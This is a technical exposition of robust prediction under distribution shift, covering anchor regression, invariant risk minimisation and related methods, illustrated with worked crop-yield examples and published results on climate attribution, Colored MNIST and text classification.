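An invalid label can also make a confounded relation look stable. If the wet climate raised yields directly by 3, that effect would cancel the difference of 3 between the two lines. Yield would average 2x at moisture x in both climates, so moisture would pass even the ordinary ICP test, although its slope would be twice the causal effect.

Additional climates provide a partial check. With three climates, each pair gives a ratio, and all the ratios should agree if the label is valid and the effect is linear. But agreement does not prove that the label is valid, because every pair would also give 0.50 if cloud reduced yields by half a unit for every unit of rainfall.

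Stronger tests exist when the input takes only two values. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) discusses letters that encourage doctors to vaccinate patients against influenza. If the outcome is also binary and the standard assumptions hold, the letters cannot change the outcome rate by more than they change the vaccination rate. A larger change would show that an assumption is wrong, but a smaller one would not show that the letters worked only through vaccination, since they may also have prompted other treatment.

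For continuous inputs such as moisture, *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves that instrument validity cannot be tested in the most general model. It also shows that fairly weak restrictions on the model make some testing possible in principle. The analyst still has to justify those restrictions, which requires an argument about how climate affects yield.

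### Anchor regression

The causal rule has the same error however much rainfall changes, but its error on the training climates is higher than the pooled rule's. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise called anchor regression. The "anchor" is an observed variable that the inputs, the target and the hidden causes do not influence, such as an environment label. Measure X and Y from their averages over all the data. For a rule that predicts b·X, the residual in environment e has a mean μₑ(b) and a variance σₑ²(b). Anchor regression minimises

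Σₑ πₑ·σₑ²(b) + γ·Σₑ πₑ·μₑ(b)²,

where πₑ is the environment's share of the data. The second sum is the part of the squared residual that the label explains. With γ = 1, the two sums add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled least squares. With γ = 0, the method ignores differences between environment averages. As γ grows, the result approaches the two-stage least squares solution, if that solution is unique.

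In the example, the residual variance within each climate is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

where the three terms come from organic matter, the moisture noise and the yield noise. The mean residuals are 1.5·(1 − b) in the wet climate and the negative of this in the dry one, so the penalty is γ·2.25·(1 − b)². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

b = (4 + 2.25γ)/(2 + 2.25γ).

The slope falls from 2 at γ = 0 to 1.47 at γ = 1 and 1.08 at γ = 10, and it approaches 1 as γ grows without limit.

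Ordinary regression software is enough for the calculation. The analyst multiplies each environment's average by √γ, leaves the deviations from that average unchanged and runs least squares on the altered data. With γ = 4, this doubles the difference in average rainfall between the two climates, as if the averages had been −1.5 and 4.5 instead of 0 and 3.

The same picture explains the guarantee. Consider a new climate whose rainfall differs from the training average of 1.5 by an amount s. The error there is the variance within a climate plus s²·(1 − b)². If s² is at most 2.25γ, the largest possible error equals the anchor objective, so minimising that objective also minimises the worst-case risk over this range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version. For any coefficients b, the anchor objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v with

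v·vᵀ ≤ γ·M·E[A·Aᵀ]·Mᵀ,

where A is the anchor and the matrix M contains its direct effects on the inputs, the target and the hidden variables. The inequality means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. In words, the protected shifts go in the same directions as the shifts in the training data, with a maximum size proportional to √γ.

The table gives the errors of five rules, all with unlimited data and a single intercept.

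| γ | Slope | Protected values of m | Error in training climates | Error at m = 4.5 | Error at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.5 only | 5.25 | 12.00 | 75.25 |
| 1 (pooled) | 1.47 | 0 to 3 | 4.06 | 5.55 | 19.56 |
| 4 | 1.18 | −1.5 to 4.5 | 4.41 | 4.64 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 1.08 | −3.2 to 6.2 | 4.70 | 4.75 | 5.17 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 1.00 | Any | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

### When a bounded guarantee is preferable

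A bounded guarantee is most useful when future shifts will probably be about as large as those in the training data, or moderately larger. If rainfall will stay between −1.5 and 4.5, setting γ = 4 keeps the error at or below 4.64, while the causal rule's error is always 5.00. To cover m = 10, the analyst would need γ of about 32, and the worst-case error would be 4.95. That is only 0.05 better than the causal rule, and underestimating the possible shift could lead to a much larger error.

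A second reason is that anchor regression does not need a valid instrument. The anchor may affect the target or the hidden causes directly, although the method then cannot identify the causal effect. In the cloudy version of the example, the slope approaches 0.50 as γ grows. If cloud keeps increasing in proportion to rainfall, a climate with m = 10 has an average yield of 5, and the rule with slope 0.50 predicts that average correctly. Its error is 7.50, compared with 23.06 for a rule with the causal slope of 1 and an intercept fitted to the training data. But if cloud stops increasing beyond the level of the wet training climate, the average yield is 8.5, and the error of the rule with slope 0.50 rises to 19.75.

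Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each day as a separate environment. For the 90th percentile of daily error, the best penalty was about γ = 2, which reduced the error by about 10% compared with ordinary least squares. They chose that γ using the same held-out days they evaluated it on, so the improvement may be slightly overstated. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35, so the right penalty depends on whether the analyst cares more about days with large errors or days with small ones.

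### Detecting forced warming

Climate scientists have used anchor regression to estimate how much recent warming is forced, meaning caused by external influences such as greenhouse gases. The rest is internal variability, which arises within the climate system. The size of this variability differs between climate models. In simulations without external changes, the standard deviation of 40-year temperature trends differs by up to a factor of ten between models. A method that relies on models that underestimate variability will overstate the certainty that the observed warming was forced.

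In *Robust detection of forced warming in the presence of potentially large climate*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) trained a linear regression on climate simulations to predict forced warming from yearly temperature maps with 2,592 grid cells. Their anchor was a continuous measure of decadal variability, not an environment label. For each simulation, they took the global temperature, subtracted its average over all runs of the same model, and smoothed the result over ten years. Nobody could do this for the real world, because it requires several runs of the same climate, but the regression uses the anchor only during training. They also added a standard penalty on large coefficients, because neighbouring grid cells have similar temperatures.

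They trained on models with low variability and tested on models with high variability. The error in 40-year forced trends rose by 72% to 79% for traditional methods, but only by 35% to 43% for anchor regression. The standard deviation of trends in unforced simulations rose by 75% to 82% for traditional methods and by 28% to 43% for anchor regression. Anchor regression gave negative weights to parts of the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where temperatures vary strongly from decade to decade. This may explain its smaller increases, because these regions partly cancelled the variability elsewhere.

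For observations from 1980 to 2019, the method's best estimate of forced warming was 0.8 °C, slightly above the observed 0.76 °C. Assuming the variability of a typical climate model, Sippel and colleagues found it extremely likely (a probability above 95%) that external influences caused at least 85% of the warming trend. The corresponding figure from global mean temperature alone was 76%. The difference between methods was much larger for the model with the highest variability, where the minimum was 56% for anchor regression and about 10% for the traditional methods.

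A bounded guarantee works well here because the main concern is that a known kind of variation may be larger than in the training models. The guarantee covers only that kind of variation. Sippel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help if all the models misrepresent the geographical pattern of variability, though they see no sign of a fundamental error in the main patterns. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) uses different anchors for a related problem. Its method is designed to detect the effect of one external influence, using the others as anchors so that changes in them disturb the estimate less.

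### Rare shifts and changes beyond the mean

The penalty in anchor regression averages over environments, so it can give little weight to a large but rare shift. Suppose 90% of the data come from environments that shift one input by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments that shift a second input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for each input. Protecting against the rare shift requires γ = 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, although none larger than 1 occurred. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) uses this example to motivate a penalty that instead averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction α of environments. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, this penalty protects against the shift of 3 in the second input, but only against shifts of 1 in the first.

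GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, can give an environment more weight just because its target is noisy. Londschien's method avoids this because the noise variance does not enter the penalty. But it is still sensitive to small samples, because random error in an environment's mean residual makes that environment look shifted. When environments are the same size, this error limits the effective penalty to about the number of examples per environment, however large γ is.

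Londschien's method still protects only against shifts in the mean. In the crop model with greenness, every variable has mean 0 in both training climates, so the anchor penalty is zero for any coefficients. Anchor regression therefore gives the same coefficients as pooled training, with an error of 3.22 in climate C.

In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) present DRIG, a method that uses changes in the mean of the noise as well as other changes, such as changes in its variance. For linear models, they prove that its predictor is robust to a class of changes that depends on the training data. Like anchor regression, DRIG can produce predictors between the best one for the training distribution and the causal one. Its guarantee concerns changes in the noise, so it would not cover the change in the crop model's coefficient linking greenness to yield.

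Other extensions replace the linear predictor. Bühlmann describes a version that can use any regression method, including random forests and neural networks. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) introduces anchor boosting, which combines the anchor penalty with gradient-boosted decision trees. Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect nonlinear predictors to behave much like the linear method, but say that the set of shifts the guarantee covers is harder to describe.

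All these guarantees depend on which changes will occur in the future, and we cannot learn this from the training data alone. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies shifts in directions that never occurred in training, for which the data only partly determine the worst-case risk. In the third example, only rainfall differs between the training climates. If organic matter in a new climate were higher by 2 on average, the causal rule's error would rise from 5 to 21. If rainfall there were at its training average, the rule with slope 2 would have an error of only 7, although it was the worst of the five when rainfall changed.

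## Learning a stable representation with invariant risk minimisation

Subset tests such as ICP assume that some of the recorded inputs have a stable relation to the target. This is rarely true for photographs and text. The same pixel can show part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so no subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow". The stable quantity is closer to the animal's shape, which a model has to compute from all the pixels together.

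In the crop model, suppose one instrument records moisture plus greenness and another records moisture minus greenness. Every subset of these two readings, including the full set, fails the ICP test in climates A and B. But half their sum is moisture, which has a stable relation to yield, and a method that can combine inputs rather than only select them could find it.

### The two-level problem

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns such a combination. Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the inputs into one or more features, and a final rule w turns the features into a prediction, written w∘Φ. IRM solves

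minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

on the condition that, in every training environment e, no other final rule has a lower risk than w when applied to Φ.

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The condition rules out features whose relation to the target changes. With squared error or log loss, and no limit on the form of w, it amounts to

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] is the same in every environment where the value h occurs.

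Only the average of the target has to match. If pests double the variance of the yield noise in climate B, moisture fails the ICP test but still meets this condition. But IRM does not solve the problem of hidden common causes. In the soil example, where unmeasured organic matter raised both moisture and yield, the average yield at a given moisture differed between climates, so the causal rule "yield equals moisture" does not meet the condition either.

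The problem has two levels because checking a single Φ means finding the best final rule in each environment separately. Training a neural network changes Φ thousands of times, so an exact check at every step would be too slow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty that is quick to compute and call the result IRMv1.

### Deriving the penalty

The obvious penalty, the distance between the shared final weights and the best weights for each environment, works badly, as the crop model shows. Suppose the representation passes on two features, X1 (moisture) and k·X2 (greenness scaled by k), and the final weights are fixed at (1, 0), so the prediction uses only moisture. We want the penalty to shrink smoothly as k goes to 0.

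In climate A, the best weights for X1 and X2 are both 0.50, so the best weights for X1 and k·X2 are 0.50 and 0.50/k. The squared distance from these weights to (1, 0) is 0.25 + 0.25/k². As k shrinks, this distance rises without limit, then drops suddenly to 0 when k reaches 0 and greenness disappears. Gradual training would move away from the right answer, because the penalty is lower for large values of k.

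The repair uses the equations that define the least-squares weights. At the best weights, the prediction error has an average product of zero with every feature:

E[Φ(Xᵉ)·(w·Φ(Xᵉ) − Yᵉ)] = 0.

Solving these equations for w requires dividing by quantities that approach zero as k shrinks. Arjovsky and colleagues instead square the left side of each feature's equation and add the squares to measure how far w is from satisfying the equations. In climate A, the sum is k².

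| k | Squared distance between weights | Squared violation of the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 25.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2,500.25 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving every feature and doubling every final weight leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the new penalty to a quarter. Training could repeat this until the penalty almost vanished, without making any relation more stable. Fixing w in advance prevents this, and the model loses no flexibility because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w.

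In fact, w can be the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors and convex losses, a predictor has a suitable split into Φ and w exactly when no environment's risk would change, to first order, if all predictions were scaled up or down slightly. So Φ can output the prediction itself, and the final rule can multiply it by a scalar s fixed at 1. The IRMv1 objective is then

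minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(d/ds Rᵉ(s·Φ) at s = 1)² ] over Φ.

The derivative is zero when 1 is the best multiplier in environment e. The weight λ balances accuracy against stability. Because the formula depends only on the risk, it also works for log loss and for neural networks, although the proof covers only the linear case.

The representation has to be flexible enough to express the stable relation. For example, if the target is the square of a single input that is normally distributed around 0, the best linear slope is 0 in every environment. The only stable linear rule therefore doesn't use the input, even though the input completely determines the target.

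### The penalty in the crop model

For squared error, the penalty in environment e is

4·(E[f²] − E[f·Y])², where f is the prediction.

With moisture alone, f = X1, and both averages equal the variance of moisture, which is 1 in climate A and 4 in climate B. The penalty is 0 in both climates because the two averages are equal in each.

The pooled rule, with weights of 4/13 on moisture and 5/13 on greenness, gives the following values.

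| Climate | E[f²] | E[f·Y] | Best multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| B | 5.38 | 5.08 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Predictions are too small in A and slightly too large in B. The pooled rule is the best one for the two climates together, so the derivatives in A and B cancel and the penalties are equal. Without the labels, we would see only the average derivative, which is 0, and would miss the problem.

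A zero penalty does not guarantee a stable rule. The rule with weights of −0.44 on moisture and 0.62 on greenness also has a penalty of 0 in both climates, and its average training error is 0.91, compared with 1.00 for moisture alone. IRM would therefore select it over the moisture-only rule, and more climates are needed to rule it out.

### The training loop

Each training step works as follows:

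1. Draw a batch of examples from every environment and compute the predictions, multiplied by s = 1.
2. Split each environment's batch at random into two halves. For each half, compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to s, then multiply the two derivatives together to estimate the penalty.
3. Add the average losses and λ times the penalty estimates over all environments, and adjust Φ to reduce the total. Leave s at 1.

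The penalty is computed from two separate halves of the data because the square of a single noisy estimate is too large on average. For moisture in climate A, the derivative for one field has mean 0 and variance 4, so the true penalty is 0, but the square of the average derivative over 100 fields would be 0.04 on average. In climate B it would be 0.16. This would wrongly push training away from moisture. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product of their average derivatives is correct on average, though it can be negative in any one step.

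The published code is a better guide for implementation than the formula in the paper because it averages the derivatives within each half of the batch. The formula sums the products over a batch without dividing by the batch size, so its penalty grows with batch size.

The penalty may need a large weight. The code's small example, which resembles the crop model, multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000.

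Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, solve the two-level problem by giving each environment its own final rule and using the average of these rules for all predictions. Training adjusts one environment's rule at a time to reduce the error in that environment, until no single adjustment helps. They prove that the averages at which this process can settle are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of the allowed final rules are also allowed. This condition allows nonlinear final rules. They report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs.

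The representation must still discard unstable inputs. If the crop model passes on moisture and greenness unchanged and the final rules are linear, the process never converges, because climate A requires average weights of 0.50 and 0.50 while climate B requires 0.20 and 0.40.

### The first demonstrations

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causes of the target and ten effects. In some versions, a hidden variable affected the causes, the effects and the target. In others, the learner saw only mixtures of the causes and effects, like the two instruments above. The team used three training environments with 1,000 examples each, and chose λ using one of them. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than pooled training or ICP in all eight versions. ICP rejected most inputs, so it gave little weight to effects but also missed many causes.

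The better-known test is Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits later used to test EIIL. Shape agrees with the target in 75% of the images. Colour agrees with it in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% in the test environment. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
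| Pooled training | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The pooled model relied mainly on colour. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than the pooled model's in training but 49.8 points higher in the test. IRM still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the model that saw only grey images. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked how often each answer occurred at each model score in the different environments. These frequencies were more similar across environments for IRM than for pooled training, but they still differed at extreme scores, where the researchers suspect there were too few examples.

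λ has to be large here because a rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence has a penalty of only 0.0075 in each training environment. Its log loss, summed over both environments, is 0.28 lower than that of the best rule based on shape. So λ has to exceed about 19 before the shape rule has a lower objective value than this colour rule.

Colored MNIST was the original demonstration of IRM. Its design suits the method because the labelled environments differ only in how often colour is misleading, while shape is equally reliable in all of them. The result shows that IRMv1 can make a neural network stop relying on a strong shortcut under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often real environments meet them.

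### Other quantities to hold constant

IRM requires the best final rule to be the same in every environment. Other methods use the environment labels to hold something else constant or to reweight the data. The table shows which rule each alternative selects in the crop model, with linear rules and unlimited data from A and B.

| Requirement across A and B | Weights on moisture and greenness | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
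|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled training) | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.22 |
| Same distribution of predictions | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest worst training error | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 3.18 |
| Equal errors | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 3.18 |
| Correct average and error variance | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many domain adaptation methods look for a representation whose distribution is the same in every environment. This makes sense when environments differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the brightness of their photographs. But moisture varies more in climate B than in A, so these methods discard it, even though it is the only input with a stable relation to yield. Every other weighted combination of moisture and greenness also varies more in B, so only a constant prediction is left.

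Matching can also fail when the classes become more or less common. Suppose half the training cases are positive, but 90% of cases are positive in the new environment. If a classifier with perfect accuracy in training has to predict "positive" equally often in both, it will do so for only half the new cases, and its accuracy there cannot exceed 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 20%, but their own figures give 60%.)

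A refinement matches the distribution separately within each class. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this method could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the digit shapes and the share of each class are the same in every environment. This method would fail if some digits became more common in one environment. For crops, the equivalent would be to compare fields with the same yield. Their average moisture is 0.50 per unit of yield in A and 0.80 in B, so this version would reject moisture too.

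GroupDRO minimises the worst training error across environments when its groups are environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard technical conditions, the result also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training errors. In the crop model, the weights are about 89% on climate A and 11% on climate B. Minimising any weighted average of the errors on A and B gives greenness a positive coefficient, so this method cannot drop greenness, even if the analyst subtracts a different baseline from each climate's error. Ahuja and colleagues point out more generally that such methods protect against new mixtures of the training environments, but a new environment is often not such a mixture.

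GroupDRO did much better on Waterbirds because its groups combined the kind of bird with the background. One group contained only waterbirds on land, so a model that relied on the background did badly there. If the labels had recorded only two countries, each with mostly typical backgrounds, a model could have relied on the background and still had low error in both.

V-REx adds a penalty for the variance of the errors across environments, on the idea that a rule based on stable relations should work equally well everywhere. Moisture has the same error in both climates, but so do many rules that use greenness, and the best of these has about half the error of moisture. With a very strong penalty, V-REx would therefore choose the same rule as GroupDRO.

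Equal errors are the wrong target when some environments are harder to predict than others. In the pest example, V-REx penalises the use of moisture because the error differs between the two climates, even though no predictor could remove that difference. IRM does not penalise it, because the best multiplier for moisture is still 1 in both climates.

### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose checking whether a classifier is calibrated in each environment separately, which is easier to interpret. A classifier is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be using a feature whose relationship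 to illness differs between the hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

For a classifier f with two classes, the requirement is

E[Y | f(X) = α, environment e] = α for every predicted probability α and every e.

Calibration in every environment is closely related to the condition in IRM. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, some relabelling of its outputs makes it calibrated in every environment without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

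Calibration is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty, which averages over all predictions in an environment. Suppose a model gives half the patients in a hospital a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, while the true rates are 88% and 71%. The first prediction is too high and the second is too low, but the two errors almost cancel in the derivative, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to 0. A calibration check on each half would find both errors.

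For regression, Wald and colleagues require both the predicted average and the predicted variance to be correct. This requirement is enough to select moisture in the crop model. The rule with weights of −0.44 and 0.62 has zero IRMv1 penalty, but its error variance is 1.21 in A and 0.61 in B, so no single predicted variance is correct in both. The drawback is that moisture would also fail the requirement if pests changed the noise in one climate.

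A model can be calibrated without being useful. If half the patients in every hospital are ill, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with ordinary accuracy. An analyst can use calibration to choose among trained models, to adjust a finished model's outputs, or to penalise a model during training.

IRM and calibration would both treat a stable symptom as unstable when the disease becomes rarer. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in every hospital. Where half the patients are ill, 80% of those with the symptom are ill, but where a tenth of patients are ill, only 31% of those with the symptom are. Both methods require this probability to stay constant, so they would reject the symptom. Matching distributions within each class would keep it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* identifies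 this as a structural difficulty for IRM whenever the target causes the inputs and the share of each class changes.

### Shortcuts in text

That 2026 study tested IRMv1 on three text-classification tasks: whether a book review is helpful, which topic a news article covers, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. The researchers kept the class shares constant and created shortcuts in three ways:

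- **From the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the", choosing it according to the label. The inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test.
- **From a hidden cause.** An unrecorded variable influenced both the label and a feature of the text. The feature followed this variable closely in training and was its exact opposite in the test.
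- **From selection.** They kept examples in which a feature happened to agree with the label 70% or 90% of the time, and tested on examples in which it disagreed.

The table gives test accuracy for pooled training, then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
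| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, though it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data that resembled the training set. The hidden cause was easier to handle than the organic matter in the soil example because it affected the shortcut and the label, but the rest of the text kept a stable relation to the label.

IRM's advantage over pooled training depends on how reliable the genuine signal is. In tuning runs on news articles with label-based shortcuts, the team varied the share of wrong labels. With no wrong labels, pooled training reached 80.7% on the test data and IRM reached 73.3% at the λ the team later adopted. With 25% wrong labels, pooled training reached 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. When the text itself predicts the topic well, a model gains less from using the shortcut, and the IRM penalty can reduce test performance.

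The researchers also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the relation between gender and profession in short biographies. For pairs of professions, they sampled two training environments in which gender matched the stereotype for 99% and 80% of people, then completely reversed the relation in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% with pooled training to 78.8% with IRM. Pairs with similar biographies gained more on average, probably because their wording offers fewer other clues. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

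The result was less clear for actors' names in film reviews. The team inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. A pretrained language model may already associate such names with good or bad films, so the names are harder to separate from the genuine signal than a neutral word would be. The table shows accuracy with a strong penalty (λ = 100).

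| Test reviews | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM was much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on unaltered reviews. Its accuracy over all test reviews was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for pooled training. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) gave 74.5% but left most of the sensitivity to names in place.

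In all these experiments, training adjusted only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model that turned text into numbers. This makes the comparison between IRM and pooled training clean, but IRM might behave differently if training could change the whole model. The team also chose λ by measuring accuracy on shifted data, which an analyst would not normally have.

### Distilling reasoning in language models

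Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applied the idea to larger language models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from worked solutions written by a larger "teacher". The student may learn to solve a problem about money but fail on the same arithmetic in a problem about doses of medicine. The team used a teacher model to rewrite each problem in four fields (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, and treated each field as an environment.

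Their method compares the changes that the four versions of a problem would make to each of the student's parameters. It multiplies the average change to a parameter by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of the changes to that parameter and τ is a constant. Parameters therefore change less when the versions would change them differently. The method compares the next training step across versions, whereas IRM compares the best final rule across environments.

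The table gives accuracy on shifted problems from the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Rewritten problems, plain average of the changes | 75.1% |
| Rewritten problems, disagreements reduced | 79.4% |

IRM and V-REx both helped, and Cheng and colleagues found V-REx more stable in training. But 10.0 of the full method's 14.3 points remained when they averaged the changes from all four fields, which amounts to pooled training on the rewritten problems. This is probably because each logical structure appears in every field, so a field's wording no longer helps to predict the solution. If an analyst can produce matched examples of this kind, they may help more than adding a penalty.

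The team also measured how much the student's internal representation changed between versions of the same problem. They report a fourfold advantage over the next-best method, but their figures of 0.031 and 0.089 give a ratio of 2.9.

### The philosophical case for invariance

Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, argues in *Against All Likelihood* that the principle applies well beyond training classifiers. Language models learn to produce probable text, but probable statements can be false. If the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" appeared often enough in the training data, a model would learn to repeat it. Independent agreement among newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias would give a person better reason to believe a claim than how often it appears.

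The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all relevant changes of viewpoint or circumstance. In the standard example from physics, observers moving at different speeds disagree about an object's length but agree on a certain combination of distance and time, so there is more reason to consider that combination real. The argument treats environments in machine learning as changes of viewpoint, and a stable relation as the counterpart of an objective fact.

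It is hard to decide which transformations are admissible. Nozick answered that science discovers them gradually, along with the facts. Lopez-Paz accepts this and compares it to the lack of any general recipe for choosing environments. The problem is serious because agreement across poorly chosen environments proves little. If greenness had the same relation to yield in every training climate, that relation would count as a fact by this standard until someone checked climate C. Similarly, if every newspaper copied a false claim from one source, the claim would look invariant across newspapers.

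Another objection is that enough data would make explicit invariance unnecessary, since a model would eventually see every relation in every setting. Lopez-Paz replies that new settings keep arising, so some predictions will always fall outside the training data. This is a good reason to want stable relations, but it does not show that IRM is the best way to find them. He acknowledges that evidence that IRM outperforms pooled training has been limited.

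For language models, he suggests testing invariance when a user asks a question. The model would list perspectives that might affect the answer, such as those of three medical specialists, answer from each one and keep only what the answers share. If the answers shared nothing, the model should decline to answer. He presents this as a sketch, without experiments. He says the main weakness is that a single model's perspectives are not independent sources. Comparing them could show that an answer depends on how someone framed the question, but not that the training data were wrong throughout. Finding such errors would require other models, outside documents or experiments.

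## How invariance penalties fail and how many environments they need

In each environment, the IRMv1 penalty tests only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error. In the crop model, four linear rules pass this test in both training climates, A and B.

| Weights on moisture and greenness | Error in A | Error in B | Average of A and B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
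| 1, 0 (causal rule) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.44, 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 7.23 |
| 0.42, −0.15 | 1.88 | 4.83 | 3.36 | 0.93 |
| 0, 0 (average yield everywhere) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |

With a strong penalty, IRM therefore selects the rule with weights −0.44 and 0.62. In climate C, that rule's error is more than twice the 3.22 from pooled training. V-REx, which penalises differences between the environments' errors, also fails here, with an error of 3.18 in C.

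Adding a third training climate, D, with v = 1 and c = 0.5, leaves only the causal rule and the zero rule with no penalty. In D, the rule with weights −0.44 and 0.62 has a penalty of 0.41 because its predictions are nearly three times too large, and the rule with weights 0.42 and −0.15 has a penalty of 0.06. IRM selects the causal rule over the zero rule because the causal rule has lower error. V-REx now selects the causal rule too, since no other linear rule has equal error in A, B and D.

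Plotting the two weights against each other shows why one more climate was enough. The rules with zero penalty in a given climate form an ellipse, and every climate's ellipse passes through the causal rule and the zero rule. The ellipses for A and B also cross at two other points, but the ellipse for D passes through neither. A third climate does not always help, however. If the third climate had v = 1 and c of about 1.34, its ellipse would also pass through the faulty rule, and IRM would still select that rule.

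### Counting environments in linear models

The inventors of IRM proved a general guarantee for linear models. They assume that the target equals a fixed linear function of some stable features plus noise, that the noise is independent of those features, and that the inputs are linear mixtures of stable and unstable features from which the stable ones can be recovered. Suppose there are d inputs and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them. If more than

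d − r + d/r

training environments are available, and they differ from one another in enough directions, then a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments.

The formula gives a sufficient number of environments, but a particular problem may need far fewer. For the two crop inputs and one combination, it gives more than three climates, although A, B and D were enough. The original Colored MNIST experiment had two environments, and its network took 392 numbers as input (a 14 × 14 image in two colours). For a linear model with that many inputs, the formula gives more than 783 environments with one combination and more than 378 with 28 combinations.

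Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that this guarantee does not say how many combinations IRM will actually keep. They derive a simpler count for classification. In their model, a label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities, and the features follow normal distributions:

stable features: mean y·μ, variance σ²
unstable features in environment e: mean y·μₑ, variance σₑ²

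The learner sees some function of these features. If that function is linear, then apart from some degenerate cases, the solution to the IRM problem is the best predictor based on the stable features exactly when there are more training environments than unstable feature dimensions. With too few, some combination of unstable features looks stable in every training environment.

An invented example shows how an invariance penalty can fail. All features have variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The single stable feature has mean y, so it predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time. Two unstable features have means 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each one's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments. The sum therefore satisfies the invariance condition, and it predicts the label correctly 98.3%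 of the time. IRM will use it together with the stable feature, for an accuracy of 99.0%. In a new environment where the unstable means are −2y and −y, this predictor's accuracy falls to 6.8%. A third training environment in which both unstable means are y would have shown that the sum is not invariant, since its mean there would be 2y.

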